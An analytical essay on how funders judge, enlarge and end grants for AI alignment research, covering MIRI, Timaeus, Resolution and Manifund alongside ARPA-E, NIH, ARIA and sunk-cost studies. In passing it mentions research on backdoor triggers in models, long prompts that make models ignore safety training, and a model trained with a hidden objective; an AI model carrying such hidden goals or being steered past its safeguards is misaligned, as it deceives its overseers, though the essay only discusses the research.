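He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored each applicant on a published scale. For instance, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised. Most programmes could tell from their own results whether they were likely to keep their funding. But the AI funders' rejection letters contained no scores, and he never learned how much they had expected his group to achieve with its budget.

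The funders' decision processes did have some formal elements. Open Philanthropy published a list of factors it considered in governance applications, including the applicant's track record and the project's cost-effectiveness. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average was high enough. But Open Philanthropy weighed its factors "holistically", and each Long-Term Future Fund score was a manager's overall opinion, so applicants still couldn't predict the outcome from their own results.

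Karnofsky had defended a flexible approach ten years earlier. He thought clear targets suited charities with a direct, well-tested use for money, such as those recommended by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. For risky work that might take many years, he preferred general goals and a high tolerance for uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's staff also wrote the case for each grant themselves, so grantees didn't have to prepare long documents.

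Another reason for the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid a common scale was that it deliberately chose managers with different principles. A scale that gave many points for a promising research direction might have counted against Turner, whose directions Habryka disliked. The policy group's head answered that a funder could overrule the score as long as it explained why in writing. He argued that scoring would still make grantmakers notice when their decisions didn't match their stated priorities.

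His argument is stronger for housing than for exploratory alignment research. Flats are close to what a housing funder wants, and they are easy to count. Papers and talks are just as easy to count, but they give little idea of whether a theory is any good. A funder that scored Kosoy on papers and talks would have had a more formal procedure but still would not have known whether her mathematics mattered.

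Part of his criticism still applies, however, because a researcher can't prepare for a renewal without knowing what the reviewer will want to find out. The procedure Davis described is a reasonable compromise because the investigator writes down questions for that particular grant, which gives the funder a fixed standard without scoring every agenda on the same scale. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's check-ins covered open questions from the approval stage, so grantees probably heard some of them.

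Giving researchers the full list at the start would have very little downside. If Habryka had told Kosoy in 2020 that he would later want someone else to explain her results to him, she would have had at least a year to find that person. Sharing the investigator's numerical predictions is riskier, since a grantee might then work towards the prediction instead of the best result.

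## What evidence led funders to enlarge grants for theoretical alignment work?

Two groups that began with small grants for alignment theory later received much larger ones, and there is enough public information to compare the grants with the research behind them. Open Philanthropy made four general grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, the first for $500,000 and the last for $7.7 million. Timaeus started with $143,000 in 2023 and three years later joined an organisation with a $160 million grant.

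### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as a group that publicised the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research on a theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations. Much of this work was about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, but 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7.

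Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so it organised a long review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra hire would contribute. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, which Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey attended. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda as a whole.

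The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another divided opinion. The advisors had the impression that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced the same total in one to three years. They also doubted the work's relevance, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That objection looks stronger now, because deep learning has driven most of AI's progress since then.

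MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. Soares, then its executive director, published the forecasts he had sent to Open Philanthropy beforehand (Soares, 2016). MIRI had estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and a 20% chance for another. It argued that reviewers would need much longer conversations with its staff to appreciate the work, whether or not it had made substantial progress.

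If that was true, an unfavorable review was no evidence against MIRI. But a group with nothing to show could make the same prediction, so a funder can't simply accept it. MIRI also didn't expect the advisors' reviews to mean much without detailed discussion. Open Philanthropy thought the warning was only about the outsiders, and it surprised MIRI by giving the advisors' reviews significant weight. They could have avoided this misunderstanding by agreeing beforehand how each kind of review would affect the decision.

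Some readers objected to the comparison with a graduate student because it seemed to measure theorem-proving, whereas they valued MIRI's search for the right concepts. One reviewer replied that they and at least some of the other reviewers also cared a lot about theory-building.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, largely for reasons other than the five results. It was unsure of its own assessment, and it credited MIRI with explaining early on why it is hard to give an AI system the right values. MIRI had also helped other useful researchers get started, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic advisor. He may have understood the work better than the others or shared more of MIRI's assumptions.

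Open Philanthropy also meant the amount to signal how much it valued MIRI, but other donors may have interpreted it differently. By late October 2016, MIRI had raised about $1.02 million from other sources, well short of the $1.6 million to $2 million it had forecast for the year, and it worried that donors now expected Open Philanthropy to pay.

Open Philanthropy thought it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To continue at that point, it expected to need at least one of the following:

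- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the theoretical research was relevant
- impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning
- new positive impact of some other kind

A group passes this test by meeting any one of its three conditions. Suppose a fruitful agenda has a 60% chance of meeting each condition and an unfruitful one has a 30% chance, independently. Then 94% of fruitful agendas and 66% of unfruitful ones would pass. If an agenda initially has a 10% chance of being fruitful, passing raises that chance to only 14%, while failing lowers it to 2%. The test can therefore help a funder decide whether to end a grant, but passing it gives little reason to enlarge one.

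### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy enlarged the grant after a year. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and it expected the $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy said the main new evidence was a very positive review of the logical induction paper, which was finished by then. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time. By definition, nobody using an efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

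The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

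The review deserved some weight because Open Philanthropy had not yet judged the quality of logical induction in 2016. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read the paper. However, the review was about technical quality, and the more serious doubt in 2016 was about relevance.

The earlier reviews still counted. Suppose 8% of reviewers would be very impressed by work from a fruitful agenda, and 2% by work from an unfruitful one. A single very positive review would then raise the chance that the agenda is fruitful from 10% to 31%. But if twelve earlier reviewers had not been very impressed, the chance would already have fallen to 5%, and the new review would raise it to only 17%. These figures are invented, and they treat all the reviews as independent opinions of equally good work. A funder could fairly discount opinions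 of MIRI's weaker papers, but it shouldn't ignore the earlier reviews when judging the enthusiastic one.

A critic on an online forum argued that such a large grant needed more justification. The critic wanted Open Philanthropy to publish an open call with precise questions, appoint a panel of experts to choose among the applicants, and renew the winner's funding only if the winner met stated milestones. The first stage might last five years and cost about €1.5 million for a team of five. Open Philanthropy could also have divided the money between two groups. The critic argued that outside experts can assess unorthodox ideas, and could have seen in 1912 that Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was worth pursuing despite its serious problems.

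A defender of the grant replied that alignment researchers didn't yet agree on which questions an open call should cover, and that existing teams would have relabelled their work to fit it. These are good objections, but they don't apply to an outside panel. Open Philanthropy had assembled such a panel the year before and could have asked several of its reviewers to read the logical induction paper.

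### Were the 2016 conditions met?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) another $2.65 million over two years. The grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), explains that Open Philanthropy saw the main pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgements set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for a $7.7 million grant in 2020, which brought the total for its four grants to MIRI to $14.6 million.

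Open Philanthropy didn't name a new theorem, experiment or outside review in either explanation. By then MIRI was keeping much of its newer research private, so outsiders had little to check.

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the main research it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. In 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

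The first two conditions from 2016 don't seem to have been met. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research's value in 2017, and *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still describes the approach as one of the most controversial in the field. Open Philanthropy didn't mention any results from the machine learning agenda when it explained the later grants. The remaining condition, new positive impact of some other kind, was so broad that it is hard to say what would not have met it.

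The failure doesn't prove that the grants were a mistake. Most long shots fail, MIRI's announcement was about its newer research rather than logical induction, and the grants also paid for workshops and a summer programme. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of Dewey's later assessment, includes the argument that MIRI was worth funding because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. That is a good reason to keep funding a small group, but a weaker reason to increase its funding several times over.

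The timing of the grants also made the conditions less useful. The deeper reassessment was due in 2018, but funding from the 2017 grant was already committed until 2020. A bad review in 2018 could have affected only later grants.

### Timaeus before its first large grant

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It links how such a model generalises with how freely its parameters can vary around a good solution without making the model worse. Timaeus's main tool, the local learning coefficient, estimates this freedom. A low value means many nearby settings work about equally well, which under the theory is a sign of a simpler solution.

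In 2023 the team behind Timaeus asked for six months' funding on Manifund to test "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. The researchers believed much of this structure appears in abrupt changes called phase transitions. They had published a research agenda, recorded over 30 hours of lectures at a summit, and done preliminary work on a toy model. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had published dozens of papers in related fields. This was good evidence that the team was serious, but it wasn't good evidence that the theory described real language models.

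Evan Hubinger, the largest contributor, had more evidence to draw on because he had previously mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the team's leaders (Richardson, 2025, *What makes a good "regrant"?*). The funding therefore depended partly on private knowledge of a person, much like the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to independent theorists.

The team proposed to finish analysing the toy model, analyse induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns), and look for phase transitions in other networks. After six months, it expected to have enough evidence to "confirm" that the approach was viable. The proposal didn't specify what results would show that the approach was not viable, so a funder couldn't have used the plan to tell whether the idea had failed.

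The team's progress reports are on Hoogland's Manifund profile (Hoogland, 2026). The final report on the first grant, from 2024, calls the project a major success. The team had published papers on the toy model and induction heads but hadn't finished classifying the weights involved in each transition. Its new priority was to show that the theory could help with alignment, not just with understanding networks.

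Timaeus' central claim had changed by the time it requested more money in 2024. Its request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reported sharp transitions in simple models but only gradual, hidden stages in larger ones. In some of those stages, the learning coefficient changed substantially while the model's error hardly moved, so the coefficient picked up changes that the usual measure missed. That makes the revision more like progress in Lakatos's sense than an excuse for a failed prediction.

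In his review for Manifund, Richardson didn't mention this change and treated the importance of phase transitions as confirmed. He described his understanding of the research as shallow. A funder that relied on the review would have learned that Timaeus was publishing papers and attracting interest, but not how well the original idea had held up.

Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects in 2024 and received $80,680. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety group FAR.AI and supported the request, praised the team's speed and thought it would change direction if its approach failed. But he hadn't evaluated the research in depth, and he remembered other elegant theories that had explained little about real networks. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's office space.

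More evidence had appeared by the end of 2024. In an interview with Filan (*38.2*, 2024), Hoogland described how a refined version of the learning coefficient had helped find a new circuit (a group of components that does a particular job) in language models. Around the same time, Timaeus reported that it could estimate the coefficient for models with billions of parameters, up from at most hundreds of millions in earlier work.

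In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, according to *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), a record from Good Ventures, which funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The stated reason was that the research "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". That was a fair description of the evidence, because the tool worked on larger models than before and had found new structure, but nobody had yet used it to make an AI system safer.

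### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI to form Resolution. The new organisation wants to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, use AI systems to speed up the work, and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving awarded it $108 million, plus up to $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs.

Resolution based its case mainly on its founders' track records and on recent progress in AI. Since late 2025, AI systems had become much better at programming and had begun contributing to research mathematics. Resolution acknowledged that no non-profit theory group had yet changed how the most advanced models work, and that all of its bets could fail. It also wanted to look for evidence that alignment is hard, so a negative result would count as useful work.

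The table compares the evidence behind each grant.

| Grant | Amount | Research evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | Five results, mostly rated unimpressive |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Logical induction, with one very positive review |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | No new finding named |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7.7 million | No new finding named |
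| Timaeus, 2023 | $143,000 | An agenda, lectures and preliminary work |
| Timaeus, 2025 | $1.56 million | Papers on small models and a tool that worked on larger ones |
| Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | The records of two teams, but no theory yet in use at AI companies |

The smallest grant to MIRI followed the most thorough public review. Coefficient Giving approved 320 times as much for Resolution within six weeks of their first conversation, and neither has published a comparable review of the research. Coefficient Giving may well have commissioned private assessments, and it had already funded Timaeus for more than a year. A portfolio of research also depends less on any one paper than MIRI's agenda did, and the delay from a long review matters more if, as Resolution believes, superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

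Some of the increase had little to do with the grantees. Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI partly because it had become less worried about signalling too much approval. Coefficient Giving also expects to spend about six times as much on the field in 2026 as in 2024, so it can make much larger grants on similar evidence. Work like Timaeus's might not have received as much funding a few years earlier.

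UK AISI's involvement also makes the evidence harder to interpret. It had funded some of Timaeus's research and worked with the group before part of AISI's team helped found Resolution. A second funder's support is weaker evidence that a research agenda is good when people at that funder also collaborate with the grantee.

In August 2026, after the large grant, Hoogland reported that Timaeus hadn't completed any of the four projects from 2024 as proposed. One led to a position paper, and some ideas from another went into a different paper. Timaeus didn't build its planned detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, but another researcher independently succeeded with a closely related method. The team never started the project on long prompts that get models to ignore their safety training, though it studied related questions.

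It would be unfair to count these as missed milestones, because Timaeus had received only 12% of the money it asked for. Scoring the list literally would also have been misleading, since it would have given Timaeus almost no credit even though another researcher's success with the backdoor method was evidence for Timaeus's ideas.

### Conditions on hiring and computing

Almost a third of Resolution's grant, $52 million, is conditional. Resolution describes the condition as a combination of hiring success and computing needs. This tranche depends on the organisation's capacity to use money rather than on what it discovers.

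The condition is easy to check, because Coefficient Giving can count staff and read a computing bill without an expert in singular learning theory. If Resolution can't hire enough good people, the funder can spend the money elsewhere. Researchers can also try difficult ideas, since an early failure won't lose them the payment. Requiring positive results would be especially bad for an organisation that also hopes to find out why alignment might not work.

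Groups can also receive more money than they can manage. Richardson worried about this with SaferAI, an AI policy group that received $100,000 through Manifund in 2025. Its leaders seemed inexperienced for how fast it was growing, so he thought extra money might do more good at a group that lacked only funding. A hiring condition partly addresses this problem, but a group can meet it and still manage its new staff badly.

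The main disadvantage is that an organisation with unfruitful ideas could hire just as quickly as one with fruitful ones. If both are equally likely to meet the condition, meeting it is no evidence that the ideas are fruitful. It may be weak evidence if good theorists join because they have read the work and believe in it. Murfet, for example, left a tenured post to work on Timaeus's agenda. But Resolution pays well above the usual non-profit and academic salaries, so people may also join for the money.

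The condition could also encourage harmful growth. Resolution recognises that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage for other groups, but it now has a financial reason to hire them quickly. The computing part of the condition is a weak test because a group that runs AI systems on open-ended problems can almost always use more computing power.

A condition on capacity is a sensible way to avoid paying for growth too early, but Coefficient Giving still needs to learn whether the research is working. It could hold a separate review before paying the $52 million. A review with a 10% chance of showing that the money would be wasted would save $5.2 million on average, about 200 times the $25,000 cost of the review in the earlier example.

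Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial funding if it can show success in exploring many lines of research in parallel. It hasn't said what would count as success. Like Open Philanthropy in 2018, the next funder may therefore have to judge a promising organisation without an agreed test of its research.

### Does later funding show that the first grant succeeded?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) claims a 53-fold return on Manifund's early support for Timaeus by treating Timaeus like a start-up. It compares the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 with $32 million, a fifth of Resolution's $160 million. At the same rate, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has given through regrantors in total.

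The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With only the $108 million that Resolution is certain to receive, the increase is 36-fold. The comparison with a start-up also omits dilution, the fall in an early investor's share as a company sells new shares. Manifund assumes that every annual round sells the same proportion of the organisation. If each sold 20%, the 2023 investors would have kept about half of their original stake after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, and their return would be 27-fold. With both changes, the return would be 18-fold.

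Even an 18-fold return would measure funding rather than research results. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI rose 15-fold, from $500,000 in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, the same year MIRI announced that its main research had failed. By Manifund's reasoning, that increase would have made the 2016 grant look like a great success.

Later funding is still some evidence of quality, especially if the new funder has studied the work independently. But early support can attract later support by itself. Hoogland told Manifund that its public backing probably played a significant role in winning money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If so, the later grants partly reflect the first regrantors' judgement rather than independently confirming it.

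Estimating a grant's return also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding without Manifund, though several months later and with less security. If so, those months may have been valuable, but Manifund can't credit its grant with all of the organisation's growth.

A reader of Manifund's post suggested that large funders repay small ones that supported a project first. Some evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are reportedly less willing to support a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to do so, and repayment could solve this problem by rewarding them for acting early. However, it would also reward them for predicting Coefficient Giving's preferences, which would make theorists whom Coefficient Giving was unlikely to support less attractive to other funders.

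The alternative is to pay early supporters according to results. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* describes a trial in which investors backed small forecasting projects and judges later rated how much good each had done. Together, the investors had valued the projects at $45,000, but the payments came to $31,000. This method could show that investors had been too optimistic, which a count of later grants could not.

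Retroactive funding would be harder to use for alignment theory, where judges might have to wait many years and still disagree. It also requires a funder who will pay for work already done. Manifund has run several markets of this kind and found that persuading such a funder was the hardest part.

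## When do funders cut or end projects, and what does stopping cost?

Funders announce new grants far more readily than early terminations. The best record of projects a funder stopped partway comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy technology. It sets milestones for each project, reviews progress every quarter and can end a project early.

### ARPA-E's record

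*ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 National Academies assessment, reports that the agency ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. The assessment committee described all 440 as completed, but elsewhere it counted only 234 that had finished by the end of 2015. If the 25 came from that smaller group, the rate was nearly 11%.

The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last between six months and four years. Program directors, who were technical experts on three-year terms, rated every project each quarter. Green meant the project was on track, yellow that it had missed milestones but could recover, and red that it had missed major milestones and might not recover. Only 7% of the quarterly ratings were red. The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

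| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had improved three months later. This probably overstates the chance of recovery, since it leaves out projects that ARPA-E ended while they were red. But some projects stayed red for several quarters and still ran to full term. A rule that ended any project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped them. The committee thought such a rule could also punish a team for something like its leader's short illness.

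All but three of the projects that ARPA-E ended were rated red in their last quarter. This doesn't prove that missed milestones caused the decisions, because the program director who gave the rating also recommended whether to continue, and might have rated a project red after losing faith in it for another reason. But 39% of projects were rated red at least once, so even counting only finished projects, ARPA-E ended little more than a quarter of those ever rated red.

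Program directors also changed the milestones. When a team missed one, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team met one easily, the director might make the next one harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't separately record edits to existing milestones.

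*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff ended projects or changed their budgets and timelines. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. But *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or timeline than to reduce it. On average, projects gained $0.2 million and half a year. Across 440 projects that would come to $88 million, so the agency's close supervision seems to have increased its overall spending.

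It is hard to tell whether ARPA-E stopped the right projects. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a reduced budget or timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects of the same final size. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to produce less than one planned at $2 million from the start. Staff may have picked out the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced output, for instance if a team had spent its first year building equipment for experiments it never got to run.

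These three accounts also overlap. Goldstein and Kearney analysed the data for the National Academies as consultants, and *Funding Breakthrough Research* has four authors, all of whom worked on the assessment in some role, so the agreement between the accounts is not independent confirmation. The accounts do show that a public funder can make stopping projects an ordinary part of its work, and that ARPA-E did so while funding projects that reviewers disliked. The committee found that ranking strictly by reviewers' scores would have excluded about half of the projects.

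### Why energy milestones transfer poorly

In one programme, ARPA-E asked for ways to store electricity at a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. If a team reaches $140, the programme director knows how much further the cost has to fall and can ask an engineer whether another six months might be enough.

If the two researchers trying to define "accidental input" have a definition that correctly sorts 31 of the 40 agreed test cases, that score doesn't show how much work remains. The last nine cases might need only a small repair, or they might show that the whole approach is wrong. With the impossibility proof from the earlier example, the score would never reach 40, but the proof might still be the most useful thing the grant produced.

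Azoulay and colleagues argue that ARPA-E's approach needs a mission with quantifiable goals and progress that staff can track. They consider it a poor fit for basic research and for aims such as revolutionising our understanding of the brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding. Much alignment theory has the same problem. The approach should work better for alignment experiments with a clear comparison, such as whether a new monitoring method catches more bad behaviour than the existing one at the same cost.

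Cancelling projects well also depends on staff. ARPA-E's programme directors all had research doctorates, and one director could support roughly 20 projects with help from technical contractors. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the agency's practices work best together, because the same expert designs the programme, chooses the projects and then supervises them. An alignment funder that adopted ARPA-E's practice of cancelling projects without hiring people who understood the work would probably end the wrong grants.

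ARPA-E copied many of its methods from the defence research agency DARPA, whose own use of milestones has varied. In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA mostly funded good people with broad aims. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, it more often set deadlines and ended projects that missed them. The share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half in this period, although its total budget stayed constant. Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, so the deadlines may not have been the main cause. Still, a funder of theory that introduces strict deadlines should watch whether its theorists leave.

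### NIH's two-phase awards

For some awards, the NIH funds a short first phase, then formally decides whether to fund a longer second one. The phases are coded R61 and R33 for ordinary research grants, and UG3 and UH3 for cooperative agreements, in which NIH staff take a larger part.

A researcher can meet every first-phase milestone and still not get the second phase of a grant. *Application Instructions for Phase II Type 4 Transition Applications*, from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), makes the second phase depend on whether the milestones were met, whether other documents are approved, and whether NIDA has the money. In an older version of this scheme, NIAID, the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute, also considered its programme priorities.

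The NIH does two things that an alignment funder could copy. Under the older scheme at NIAID, outside reviewers examined the proposed milestones before the award, and staff then negotiated them with the applicant, which gave two chances to catch a bad milestone before it did any harm. The NIH also schedules the continuation decision early. According to *Phased and Transition Awards*, guidance from the NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), researchers usually apply for the second phase 60 days before the first-phase budget ends. If staff decide promptly, the team can avoid the gaps in pay that drove people out of biomedical labs.

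In 2014 the NIH began a small programme of low-cost trials of treatments in everyday medical care. *Framing the conversation*, a paper about the programme, reports that five of the six trials went on to the four-year second phase. With only six trials, the underlying pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, and the rates for NIH laboratory research awards may be quite different.

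The gate could be useful despite its high pass rate. It was meant only to identify infeasible trials before the NIH paid for four more years. In the first phase, investigators built partnerships, ran feasibility studies and finished their protocols. NIH staff also worked with them to set and track milestones, as *Is this study feasible?* describes, so some teams may have passed because someone noticed a problem in time.

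These tasks test whether a team can run a trial, not whether the treatment works. An alignment funder could also test feasibility, for instance by checking that outside experts have agreed on the test cases. Passing that check, like meeting Resolution's hiring condition, would provide little evidence about whether the central idea is right.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers sometimes stop a project because of their own evidence, before any funder tells them to. MIRI's leaders did so in 2020, though they had kept much of the work private. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

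A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could recognise, such as flattery or a request for help with a crime. Many groups were working on this method, and Google DeepMind had released a large public collection of these autoencoders the year before.

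Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users wrote to a model (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025). They compared a detector that used the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a weighted sum of the model's raw activity from labelled examples.

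The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. The detectors built on a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. To test the method more fairly, the researchers then trained autoencoders on conversations, which resembled the test data more closely. This closed part of the gap, but the linear probe still did better.

Another group had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, where the group thought autoencoders were most likely to help. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage over a good set of simpler methods. Two members of the Google DeepMind team were co-authors, so the studies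 weren't fully independent, but with 113 datasets, one badly chosen task is unlikely to explain the result.

The evidence was about detecting concepts that researchers had already named. Meanwhile, Anthropic researchers had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using several techniques that included sparse autoencoders (Marks and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Later in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the difference between these two tasks explains the conflicting results. They recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring what a model or dataset contains when nobody has labelled examples to train a linear probe.

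Google DeepMind didn't abandon the tool either. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its newer open models. The March decision therefore looks like a sensible redirection. The team stopped putting most of its effort into improving a method that had performed worse than one that needed fewer resources, and other people could still use the method where no such alternative existed.

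Stopping was easier for these researchers than it would be for most grantees because their experiments were fairly quick and had a right answer, and there was a simple rival method to compare with. The researchers also kept their jobs. An independent researcher who reports two months before a renewal that their method lost to a much simpler one may be out of work, so they have an obvious reason to run one more experiment instead.

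### Evidence, outside progress and money

In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, a funder may stop because new evidence has lowered p, the chance that the agenda is fruitful. A funder may also stop because V, the value of success, has fallen, or because c, the real cost of the money, has risen. Another funder's response should depend on which of these reasons led to the decision.

ARIA, a British government research agency inspired by DARPA, dropped part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because that part's value had changed. The programme aimed to build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. People would write a formal model of, say, an electricity grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then have to supply a proof, or some other certificate a computer could check, that its plan met the specification.

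One part of ARIA's programme was to build the mathematical tools, and another was to develop AI systems that could use them. ARIA funded early work on the AI systems and planned to give a single organisation about £18 million to develop them, but it later dropped that phase. It explained that frontier AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably be able to do this work anyway, and it chose to broaden the tools instead.

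ARIA's reason was that £18 million buys much less if a company is likely to produce the same capability anyway. This didn't depend on the applicants having done badly or on machine-checked guarantees being a bad idea. If anything, ARIA now expected one of the technical obstacles to disappear. Suppose the likely company work halves V in the running example, from $30 million to $15 million. The break-even probability then doubles from 6.7% to 13.3%, and an agenda with a 10% chance of being fruitful is no longer worth funding for its next stage. Another funder that shares ARIA's forecast should stay out too, although if the forecast is wrong, they will all have left the same work unfunded.

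By early July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had just under $1 million left, and it had been spending about $1 million a month. It didn't know how much more it would raise, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its newly raised standard.

A shortage of money raises c, because each dollar spent now displaces something better. If the $2 million next stage would have produced $4 million of value elsewhere, the break-even probability again doubles to 13.3%. The research itself hasn't changed, so a funder with more money should be keen to take it on. Other funders should therefore treat the 40% as projects they might support, but they can do so only if the first funder tells them why it didn't pay.

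Politics can have the same effect. The Department of Energy once reviewed its awards, including ARPA-E's, against the administration's priorities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the uncertainty delayed projects and made it hard for teams to keep or hire staff. These projects had already passed a demanding selection, and the delay was unrelated to their results.

A funder that ends a grant should therefore record the reason and explain it plainly enough that the grantee can repeat it to someone else. Either "we no longer expect the main theorem to be true" or "we ran out of money in July" would be useful to the next funder.

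### Why funders stop too late

People often find it hard to give up a project they chose, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played the part of a company's finance chief.

Some students chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while the others read that a predecessor had made that choice. Half of all the students then read that the chosen division had improved over the next five years, and half read that it had declined. Finally, all of them divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

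Students whose own choice of division had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money, compared with averages of between $8 million and $10 million in the other three groups. Staw thought people were justifying their first decision. The bad news can't explain the difference, because students who inherited the failing choice had read the same figures and gave less. Some students might have had their own reasons for believing in the division they picked, but then those who picked a successful division should also have favoured it strongly, and they didn't.

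Later attempts have given mixed results. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek tested the finding on marketing decisions in *Escalation Bias* (1993) and found no such effect. Sleesman and colleagues pooled decades of studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and concluded that personal responsibility does make people more likely to continue. A pooled estimate can be too high if researchers don't publish studies that found no effect. The Many Labs project avoided that problem when it repeated a simpler test of sunk costs on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples (Klein and colleagues, 2014). It found a small but real effect. Participants were somewhat more likely to say they would go to a football match in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free.

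*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), a field study, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to admit that loans had gone bad after their senior managers had changed. New managers have no reason to defend the old loans, but they also benefit from blaming as many losses as possible on their predecessors.

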